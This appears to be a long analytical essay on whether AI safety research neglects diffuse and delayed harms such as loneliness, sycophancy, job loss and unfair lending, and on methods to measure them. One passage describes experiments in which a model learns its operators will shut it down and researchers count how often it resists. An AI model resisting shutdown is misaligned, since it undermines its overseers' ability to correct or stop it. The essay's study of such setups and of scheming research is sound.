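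The model fits some kinds of safety work better than others. A company team whose managers judge it by the rate of flagged replies is in much the same position as the researcher with the bonus. Universities and conferences mostly reward publications, and an interview study of lonely chatbot users can count as a publication just as a new benchmark can. For academics, countable failures have an advantage only if they make papers quicker to write or easier to get past reviewers. That is plausible, because a reviewer can see at once whether a new method beats the old score, but it is a weaker incentive than a bonus.

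The example also assumes that time spent on one topic is taken from the other. If work on countable failures produces tools that help researchers study diffuse harm, rewarding that work could advance research on both.

### Goodhart's law

People often explain the trouble with safety metrics by *Goodhart's law*, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This is the popular form of a claim the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control.

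Goodhart's law describes a different failure from the one in the two-task model, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's article includes an example of each. When a teacher neglects creative writing to drill basic skills, the test stays accurate because the pupils do get better at basic skills. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils answers to the statewide test to improve her performance rating. Their scores were then a poor measure of their skills, as Goodhart's law would predict.

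A developer that trains a model on the benchmark's own prompts has the Greenville problem, and could fix it with fresh or secret prompts. Another developer might have a genuinely low rate of flagged replies, but its staff might have no time left to study dependence on chatbots. Better prompts would not solve that problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are to weaken the rewards for the measured task or to split the two tasks into separate jobs.

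Evidence for Goodhart's law is therefore not evidence that counting draws research away from other harms. Testing that claim requires data on what researchers work on, and three recent literature reviews provide some.

### What researchers measure

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 257 papers and collected 791 measures meant to show whether an AI system follows an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy. They searched computing publications, mostly from 2017 to 2023, and recorded which part of the system each measure assesses, what harm it relates to and whether it has a threshold. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently and resolved their disagreements. They coded the rest together, with the lead author doing most of the coding.

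Of the measures, 57% assess the model, 43% assess its output, and 25% assess how users interact with the output. Some measures belong to more than one group. None of the papers discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

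These findings support the complaint about delayed and cumulative harm much more strongly than the complaint about diffuse harm. Unfairness is often a diffuse harm, yet 46% of the measures concern fairness, and many of those compare groups, for example by dividing one group's rate of loan approvals by another's. Other diffuse harms seem to lack measures. Rismani and colleagues linked 205 measures to harm to society at large, but all of these concern the environment or people's access to information, mainly whether people can understand how a system works. None concerns politics, culture or the economy.

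The number of measures also doesn't reliably show how much research a topic gets. Researchers who disagree about a topic may propose dozens of competing measures for it, even if they study it no more than a topic with one settled measure. The sample includes only computing papers that proposed a measure, so it leaves out work by sociologists who study a harm without quantifying it.

Carbon emissions are the important exception. A few papers tracked energy use or emissions throughout training and deployment, and they were among the only ones to build time into the measure. Of the 17 sustainability measures, 15 assess the whole system. Researchers have developed these measures even though emissions are diffuse and do their damage over decades, which by the usual argument should make them hard to measure.

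Carbon emissions from training probably still get researchers' attention because they have an agreed unit. A training run that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour emits 400 tonnes, which can be added to another company's 100 tonnes. Climate scientists have already linked total emissions to warming, so nobody has to trace a particular flood to a particular training run. Users' loss of judgement has no such unit, and there is no obvious way to add one user's loss to another's.

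### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six US universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, then used a language model to sort them into eight categories by title and abstract. For most of the analysis, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

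The companies' safety research concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. A separate keyword search covered risks and settings that matter once people use a system, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false claims and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' generative-AI papers and 6% of the universities' mentioned any of these. On behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy, Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of 6 company papers and 16 university papers, none of which were about chatbot addiction or relationships with chatbots.

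Strauss and colleagues' keywords probably missed some relevant work. The behavioural search used words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive", so it would have missed a paper about loneliness or emotional dependence that contained none of them. They also left out system cards, in which Anthropic has since reported its audits for sycophancy. Their data end a month before OpenAI's GPT-4o update made sycophancy a much more prominent problem.

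Even if the gap is real, countability is a poor explanation for much of it. Copyright had the fewest papers of any area, the equivalent of three from universities and two from companies, although nearly 30 copyright lawsuits were under way against AI developers and lawsuits are easy to count. Invented facts and coding errors are also discrete failures that can be counted. Companies can measure harm in use more easily than outsiders can because they hold the logs of what people do with their products. If ease of measurement decided what people study, companies should have published a larger share of papers on deployment than universities did, but they published a smaller one.

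Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk. Detailed logs can reveal bias or manipulation, so a company may not want to give them to people who could sue it. Meta's trouble with its own survey data suggests that this worry is realistic. Their one argument about countability is that benchmarks can test only what researchers already know how to measure, because someone has to label every item in advance. But their data can't show how much of the gap comes from this limit and how much from the fear of lawsuits.

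### What safety papers contain

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a much larger review published in November, covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass confirmed 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers and coded their methods.

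| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Analyse a model's internal workings | 38% | 2% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |

The largest topic, with 761 papers, is interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model. An interpretability paper can report an automated score for how well its explanation fits the model without counting any failures, so the 94% is not the share of safety research devoted to counting failures.

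The 11% figure depends partly on definitions. Silva defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and generally put social bias under ethics. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people. A second language model gave the same labels for social harm 85% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70), so the coding is fairly consistent, but it still depends on those definitions. The sample also excludes workshops, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. These choices don't explain the rarity of studies of people as easily. A paper that followed chatbot users for a year would fit none of the most common methods.

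The trends give little support to the idea that safety research took researchers away from ethics. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers the conferences accepted. Over the same years, ethics research grew from 318 papers to 1,213, somewhat faster than the conferences did. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. Ethics research might also have grown faster without the growth in safety research. A study could test this by tracking researchers who published on ethics before 2022 and counting how many changed subject.

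Environmental harm can be measured in carbon emissions, but only 33 of the 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about environmental and societal impact. This suggests that a good unit of measurement is not enough to attract research.

Silva also points to evidence for the stronger claim that counting can make other harms worse. Several papers in the sample found that alignment training, hate speech classifiers and methods for removing toxic language harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. In such cases, trying to reduce one kind of failure causes harm that the score for that failure doesn't measure. The papers show that this happens, but not how often.

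### Attention without events

The best evidence against the complaint is that catastrophic AI risk has attracted a great deal of attention even though no such catastrophe has happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, show that researchers and organisations often define the whole field by catastrophic harm from future systems, and that this usage is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They think the definition is too narrow because it pushes bias, misinformation and privacy to the margins. Researchers have hundreds of measures of bias but none of extinction, so a field that cared only about countable failures would have focused on bias instead.

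The same pattern appears in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Silva reports that these frameworks agree on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as the risks that should trigger extra safeguards. Most have no trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. One explanation is that the agreed risks are more severe. Silva argues that the omission has more to do with whose harm is taken seriously, and traces it to an idea of humanity that has excluded Black people. Neither explanation depends on how easily a harm can be counted.

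There is also a literature on slow harm. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI replaced more and more of these contributions, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want, even if each replacement made sense to those who chose it. The harm would be diffuse, delayed and cumulative.

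The paper came a year after Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and a year before the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. Researchers who believe the field overlooks slow harm have found readers and publishers for the idea, though three papers are too few to show that the literature is growing.

The meaning of "safety" has also widened. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the term *concept creep* from psychology, where it describes how concepts of harm expand over time. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It came to include milder acts (vertical creep) and new settings such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep).

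Engineers traditionally called a system safe if it posed no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Harm to health mostly meant physical injury and severe psychological damage. Fearnley and Habli find that discussions of safe AI now also cover systemic injustice and existential risk (horizontal creep) and users' everyday emotional wellbeing (vertical creep). For example, Britain's AI Safety Institute listed psychological effects, influence on democracy and systemic discrimination among the properties of a system relevant to safety.

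Most of these additions are hard to count, so the trend is evidence against the complaint. But Fearnley and Habli argue from chosen examples and don't count how often people use "safety" in each sense. The broader meaning may also not last. The British institute has since renamed itself the AI Security Institute. Critics of counting should take seriously Fearnley and Habli's warning that if every bad effect of AI is a safety issue, the term may become too vague to guide anyone's work.

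### Argument and experiment

Safety experiments can focus on very different dangers from the ones people worry about. Silva classified only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) as mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. These are the dangers that feature most in the public case for AI safety. There were 422 papers on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

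This difference partly reflects where people publish, because companies and independent evaluators often report tests of dangerous capabilities outside conferences. Papers by researchers who work on interpretability or alignment because they fear a catastrophe also count under those headings, but the difference is still large.

Something similar is true of less dramatic harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe lists of potential harms that include overreliance on AI, economic inequality and environmental damage. Their example of a safety evaluation for harmful output, though, tests whether a language model will produce hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Most of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review also test single exchanges.

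Countability may influence how researchers study a danger more than whether they worry about it. Someone who fears an AI takeover can build a small version of the situation, such as a simulated office where a model learns that its operators will shut it down, and count how often it resists. The count is a proxy, perhaps a poor one, but it gives the experiment a result. Nobody has an equally convenient small version of gradual disempowerment, because a week-long experiment can't reproduce twenty years of small decisions by thousands of employers. A sudden catastrophe that has never happened can therefore be easier to study by experiment than a slow change that may already be under way.

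Harding and Kirk-Giannini's remedy is to treat all research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety research, and to judge each project on its merits. They acknowledge, however, that such research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and that someone with enough information could measure whether it had occurred. When an assistant gradually changes how a person thinks, researchers may have to establish that the change is harmful and that it can be measured. Even their broad definition might leave some of that work to philosophers and social scientists.

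### How much evidence a policy needs

People also disagree in politics about what to do when a harm has left little evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic AI risk, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take the more moderate position that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies.

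There is a good case for this position. Strict rules are costly and hard to repeal, and someone with enough imagination can describe a terrible future for any technology. A government that acted on every such story would have no principled way to choose between them.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample, so a government that waits for proof will act on some harms and miss others. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation.

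Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two types of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their systems, while *process regulation* limits how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because such rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, regular reports on a system's effects after release, and protection for whistleblowers.

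Developers might object that this is a lot of paperwork, or that it will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that major companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding items, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers that they were necessary.

The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, though Casper and colleagues complain that they don't say what regulators should do about these measures. Casper and colleagues criticise five of the seventeen authors on the Bommasani paper for not listing their ties to AI companies. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the paper's argument is wrong.

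Process rules are probably the better response to uncertainty, but they won't necessarily produce evidence about slow harm. One of the 15 goals is incident reporting, which has the same gaps as incident databases. Europe's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to assess diffuse risks, but their first assessments were mostly about content. A duty to report on effects after release would produce more evidence about slow harm if it specified which effects to track and for how long.

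California's legislative history fits Casper and colleagues' distinction quite well. A year after the veto, the state adopted SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents. Evidence of catastrophe was still thin, but the law required less of developers than the vetoed bill.

### Tractability and division of labour

A harm may also get little research because work on other problems is more likely to succeed, and it makes sense to start with those. Suppose a diffuse harm does 100 units of damage a year and a countable one does 40. If a year's work has a 1% chance of removing a tenth of the diffuse harm, its expected benefit is 0.1 units a year. If it has a 5% chance of removing a tenth of the countable harm, the expected benefit is 0.2 units a year, so working on the smaller harm would do twice as much good in expectation.

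Countability and tractability are hard to separate, though. Work on the diffuse harm may have a lower chance of success partly because nobody can tell whether a remedy worked. In that case countability does influence what gets studied, and the remaining question is whether that influence is bad. The answer depends largely on how far ahead people look. If five years of work on a better measure would raise the chance of success from 1% to 5%, each later year of research would be worth 0.5 units, more than work on the countable harm. But a researcher who needs a publication by next summer has little reason to spend five years on the measure.

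Division of labour could also explain why safety papers so rarely study people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, even if the two workers have identical abilities. The employer can then give the first worker strong incentives without causing the other tasks to be neglected. By analogy, machine learning researchers might score models while psychologists and sociologists follow users. Silva's figures are consistent with this, since ethics papers study people about ten times as often as safety papers do. All ten conferences are in computing or AI ethics, so the figures exclude work in psychology or medical journals.

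In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however, one employer assigns both jobs and pays for both. No one does this for AI research. The people who would study long-term effects need data that companies don't share, as Strauss and colleagues emphasise, and their results have to reach whoever decides on a release. A psychologist who finds that a chatbot makes its users more dependent can publish the finding, but a company's launch rules may not take it into account. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work more closely together, which would help with this.

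### A baseline for fair attention

Calling a harm neglected requires some idea of how much attention it should get. Researchers should be divided among topics so that moving one of them from any topic to another would not prevent more harm overall. This is a better rule than giving each harm an equal share, which would be absurd, or a share in proportion to its size, which would ignore how easy each harm is to reduce.

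Even this rule's answer depends on how quickly returns diminish. Take 100 researchers and two topics, and let $a_i$ combine the size of harm $i$ with how tractable it is. If $n_i$ researchers prevent $a_i\sqrt{n_i}$ units of harm, the best allocation is proportional to $a_i^2$. If they prevent $a_i \ln n_i$ units, it is proportional to $a_i$. When one topic's $a$ is three times the other's, the square root gives a split of 90 to 10 and the logarithm 75 to 25. A ratio of 90 papers on countable failures to 10 on diffuse harm could therefore reflect the best allocation or a serious imbalance.

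A usable baseline would also have to include work outside computer science and inside companies, and assign a value to research that only makes later research possible. Most importantly, it would need an estimate of how large the diffuse harms are, which is missing. A range might be enough in some cases. If a harm deserved more researchers than it has even on the lowest credible estimate of its size, one could call it neglected.

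Even without a baseline, researchers could test whether countability affects how much research a harm gets by studying a harm that suddenly became easier to count. Rismani and colleagues mention an online calculator that estimates the emissions of a training run from the hardware, the time and the location. If papers on AI's emissions multiplied after such tools appeared, while papers on an environmental harm without a calculator did not, that would be good evidence that countability attracts research. The comparison would have to account for the earlier trend, because interest in emissions may already have been rising when people built the calculators.

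## Ways to measure diffuse and delayed harm

Unlike carbon emissions, lost judgement and weakened friendships have no agreed unit, so researchers have to measure them indirectly, by following people through a trial, searching large numbers of conversations, comparing population statistics or modelling what happens after a decision. These methods can detect harm even when there is no identifiable failure, but they tend to cost more than counting failures and are easier to get wrong.

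### Trials that last for weeks

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each person a version of a chatbot. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference at the end is evidence that the chatbot caused it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

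Fang and colleagues didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, so their trial can't show whether heavy use made participants lonelier or lonelier participants used it more. Another trial could ask a random half of its participants to cut down, then compare the two halves, including the people who ignored the request. If only one person in five complied, the average difference would be a fifth of the effect on those who did, and the trial would need 25 times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone complied.

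Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported significant differences between the assigned conditions. The researchers no longer report those effects, although the experiment is the same.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific cause, sycophancy, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots used the same language model with different instructions. For the neutral version, a second step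 removed any validating language from the replies.

Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's, or 0.19 standard deviations.

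The evidence for these effects is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the four primary outcomes the researchers named in advance, only the preference for AI advice showed a significant effect. There was no significant effect on feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility or people's tendency to rate themselves above average. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and people in the sycophantic group spent no less time with others. The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and then persisted, which is evidence that the effect lasts for three weeks, but not that it keeps growing.

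Ordinary use could have larger effects than the trial did, because many commercial assistants remember what users told them before, while the trial's chatbot forgot each conversation. The effects could also be smaller, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, which is where flattery is most likely to matter.

A trial's result also depends on its comparison group. 404 Media describes a trial with new university students in which texting with a randomly chosen person had a significant effect, but talking to a chatbot did not. In another study from the same laboratory, more than 2,000 people answered questions every three months for a year, and those who used chatbots more were lonelier. A year is a more realistic period for measuring slow harm, but this study has the same problem as the usage figures from the four-week trial, because people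 chose how much to use a chatbot.

### Small effects need large trials

If $d$ is the size of an effect in standard deviations, a trial with two equal groups needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. An effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group. An effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300, because dividing the effect by four multiplies the sample by sixteen.

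With roughly 340 people per group, the sycophancy trial could reliably detect effects of about 0.21, close to the ones it found. If the true effect were only 0.05, a trial of that size would still get a significant result about one time in ten, but its estimate would be at least 0.15, three or more times the true effect. Significant effects near a trial's detection limit therefore often shrink when someone repeats the study with more people.

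An effect of 0.05 standard deviations can still matter. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 5% of people are severely lonely. If a chatbot makes everyone lonelier by that amount, the share rises to about 5.5%. Among 100 million users, roughly half a million more people would be severely lonely.

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure people before the trial as well as after it. If the two measurements correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the required sample, to about 3,200 per group. Researchers also have to allow for dropouts. About 16% of the chatbot users in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial didn't complete all 12 sessions.

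### Searching conversations for signs of harm

A company that runs software over its own logs can study far more people than a trial can. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* analysed more than 4 million conversations for emotional cues this way and combined the results with a survey of over 4,000 users.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of distress or emotional reliance in a given week. It defined worrying reliance as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being.

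In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to form distorted beliefs about reality, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

| What the software looked for | Unit | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users in a week | 0.07% |
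| OpenAI: explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI: signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Users in a week | 0.15% |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort value judgements | Conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort actions | Conversations | 1 in 6,000 |

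The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because one company reports a share of users and the other a share of conversations. Neither set measures harm done by the chatbot. Someone may already be suicidal before using ChatGPT, and the word "potential" in the Anthropic study means the researchers usually couldn't tell what the person went on to believe or do.

Validation is difficult for the same reason. OpenAI asked clinicians to judge the model's replies in difficult conversations, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers checked their classifier against human labels. Both checks help to establish whether software's judgements match a careful reader's, but even a careful reader can't tell from the log what happened to the user.

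To some extent, these methods create a new kind of flagged event, because a classifier applies a written definition to a piece of text and adds one to a total if it matches. But unlike the totals in incident databases, this total has a denominator, and it includes people who would never have reported a problem. The companies also looked for patterns that break no content rule, such as emotional attachment, so their methods cover more than software that can only recognise forbidden answers.

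The estimates do not follow individuals over time. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the 0.15% who show signs of attachment in a given week are about 1.2 million people. They could be the same people every week or a different group each time, which would add up to more than 60 million over a year. A weekly rate cannot distinguish long attachments among a small group from brief ones among a large group, and these are very different problems. OpenAI could find out which is happening by following accounts over time, and could publish how many weeks each person's signs of attachment lasted.

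The measure can also become an ordinary test score. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists emotional reliance beside harassment and extremism in a table of benchmark results. The score rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version. The score gives developers a useful target, but it covers only replies to selected test conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, and the test can't measure whether users have become less dependent.

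More recently, OpenAI has tried to detect danger that becomes clear only over time, using signals "spread across messages". Its system uses safety summaries to give the model relevant context. So far it covers only self-harm and harm to others, both of which can end in an easily recognised event.

The Anthropic study also compared its ratings with users' own. Conversations with more disempowering potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted value judgement or plan, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore probably miss those false beliefs. Similarly, in another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three, mostly because it was easy to talk to and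 seemed to understand them.

### Jobs that disappear for several reasons

Official statistics and employment records cover people whether or not they use AI. They can show a large change in society, but they rarely show what caused it.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

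AI's effect is the difference between actual employment and what employment would have been without AI. Nobody observed the second figure, so the 5.3% fall isn't an estimate of that effect. The employment records fit either of two assumptions about employment without AI. If it would have kept growing at 3% a year, it would have been about 8% above its old peak by the autumn of 2026, and the shortfall would be nearly 14% of that peak. If better websites and tighter budgets would have shrunk it by 2% a year anyway, AI would explain almost none of the decline.

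The Philippines has one of the world's largest call-centre industries. The country's outsourcing industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its association (*The Straits Times*, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). This figure includes other office work, so it doesn't show that call centres grew. Even if they did, AI could still have destroyed jobs. Suppose an American bank closes a call centre, gives half the calls to a chatbot and sends the rest to Manila. The United States then loses more jobs than the chatbot replaced, because some of the work moved to the Philippines and created jobs there.

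Economists often estimate what would have happened otherwise using *difference in differences*. If employment fell by 8% at firms that adopted chatbots and 3% at similar firms that didn't, they would attribute the extra five percentage points to chatbots. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend and didn't affect each other. Firms that adopt chatbots may already be in trouble, and their customers may move to competitors without chatbots, which would raise employment in the comparison group.

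### Fair loans that leave borrowers worse off

Researchers sometimes know enough about how a decision affects people to calculate its later consequences. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) does this for bank loans. In its model, a lending rule can pass a fairness test on the day of the decision and later harm the group it was meant to protect.

The model starts with each applicant's credit score and the probability $\rho$ that someone with this score repays. In the main simulation, a borrower gains 75 points for repaying and loses 150 for defaulting, so the expected change is

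$$\Delta = 75\rho - 150(1-\rho)$$

Lending raises borrowers' credit scores on average if the probability of repayment, $\rho$, is above two thirds. Banks are more cautious because a default usually costs them several times what a repaid loan earns. If it costs four times as much, lending is profitable only when $\rho$ is above 80%. A bank that only maximises profit therefore avoids loans that would lower borrowers' scores on average.

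Suppose the law requires *demographic parity*, meaning the bank must lend to the same share of each group. If the disadvantaged group is small, making some bad loans to it may be cheaper than turning away many good customers from the larger group. Consider an invented group of 100 people, where 20 each have a 95% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

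| Loans to the group | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +12.75 |
| 40 | +16.5 |
| 70 | −1.5 |

In a group of 100 people, 40 loans would benefit the group more than the 20 the bank would choose for profit. But if the bank lends to 70% of the larger group, parity requires it to make 70 loans in this group too, and the harm from defaults outweighs the benefits. The bank would still get a perfect score on a measure of equal treatment. The harm appears only later, as an average change across the group that can't be attributed to any single loan.

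Liu and colleagues then ran the model on about 300,000 real credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned. Another fairness rule, which requires equal lending rates among people who would repay, lowered no group's average in either case. Fairness rules also do better if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, because they partly correct the bank's excessive caution.

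The scores are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the 75-point gain and the 150-point penalty. In the invented example, halving the penalty turns the loss of 1.5 points after 70 loans into a gain of 16.5. The model also assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same on average, and it covers only one round of decisions. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) points out that the credit score is a proxy for financial well-being. Someone might accept a lower score to get a loan that let them move out of a violent home.

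Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. The method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) doesn't need a formula for how loans affect people. Instead, the bank collects data on earlier applicants, such as their savings two years after the decision, and the method uses these data to limit the risk of harm with high confidence. This solves the modelling problem only if the bank can wait two years for the data and lending conditions haven't changed much by then.

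Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that a fairer lending policy can look costly at first but turn out better for everyone when borrowers near the approval cutoff become better customers by repaying. A bank that judged the policy on old data would reject it, because those data don't include the people whose prospects the loans improved.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a better score after deployment doesn't mean borrowers are better off. The bank's accuracy at predicting repayment can improve when borrowers default and their credit scores fall, because clearly bad risks are easier to classify. One measure of unfairness counts qualified people whom the bank turned down, so it improves if rejection damages their prospects enough that they are no longer qualified.

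*Performative Prediction* (2023) treats delayed impact, as in the lending model, as one example of predictions that change what they predict. It argues that people should evaluate a model by its effects after deployment as well as its accuracy beforehand. Researchers can at least write down a plausible link from a lending decision to its outcome, but they have no comparable formula for how a month of agreeable replies changes someone's willingness to listen to a friend.

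### Deciding what counts as harm

A trial can show that a chatbot changed people without showing whether the change was bad. If participants become more willing to ask an AI for advice, whether that leaves them better or worse off may depend on how good their friends' advice is. The fall in social satisfaction looks more clearly harmful, but it could also mean that people had noticed something missing from their relationships and might do something about it.

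Li and colleagues suggest checking whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives and felt able to decline it. This is better than asking only whether someone followed the advice, because people often follow good advice. The questions still require a judgement about how much independence a person should have. Stating that judgement before the trial lets critics dispute it, and is more honest than hiding it in an overall well-being score.

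Researchers who are unsure what to measure are also tempted to measure everything. If a chatbot has no effect at all and a trial tests 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each outcome, but that makes small effects harder to find. With a simple correction for 20 outcomes, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 12,000 people per group instead of 6,300.

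Ibrahim and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, which prevents researchers from running many tests and calling the best result the main one. They corrected for comparing the sycophantic chatbot with several other conditions, but only within each hypothesis, so the correction doesn't cover all the outcomes together. Researchers should repeat the trial with social satisfaction as the primary outcome before a regulator relies on the finding about it.

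### Privacy and slow results

To find out whether a person's judgement has narrowed over six months, a company has to keep six months of that person's conversations, or some record of their contents. The conversations may include the most private things the person has ever written. Li and colleagues warn that such research must not become "a justification for unlimited surveillance", and recommend collecting less data, asking for consent, limiting how long companies keep records and controlling who can read them.

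Privacy limits make slow harm harder to study. People who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, and a company that deletes logs after 30 days can't use them to study a harm that takes a year. Still, collecting conversations and survey answers from several thousand consenting users would reveal more about slow harm than scanning everybody's messages with software, because the surveys would cover what happened to people outside the conversation. It would also avoid building a psychological profile of every customer.

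Measuring diffuse and delayed harm also takes time. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was over a year old when the experiments began. Researchers can check whether a result is likely to carry over to newer models by testing one feature, such as persistent memory or constant agreement, in several of them.

### Staged release and proportionate evidence

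Developers can reasonably object that they can't delay every product for years while researchers look for small effects. Delays also keep products from people who would benefit from them.

One reply is *staged release*. A company could give a new memory feature to a randomly chosen 5% of users, wait three months, survey users with and without it, and expand the release if it finds no serious problem. The sample sizes that make academic trials expensive are small for a large platform. Two groups of 6,300 would be enough to detect an effect of 0.05. Even if just one person in twenty answered the survey, the company would need to invite only about 250,000 people.

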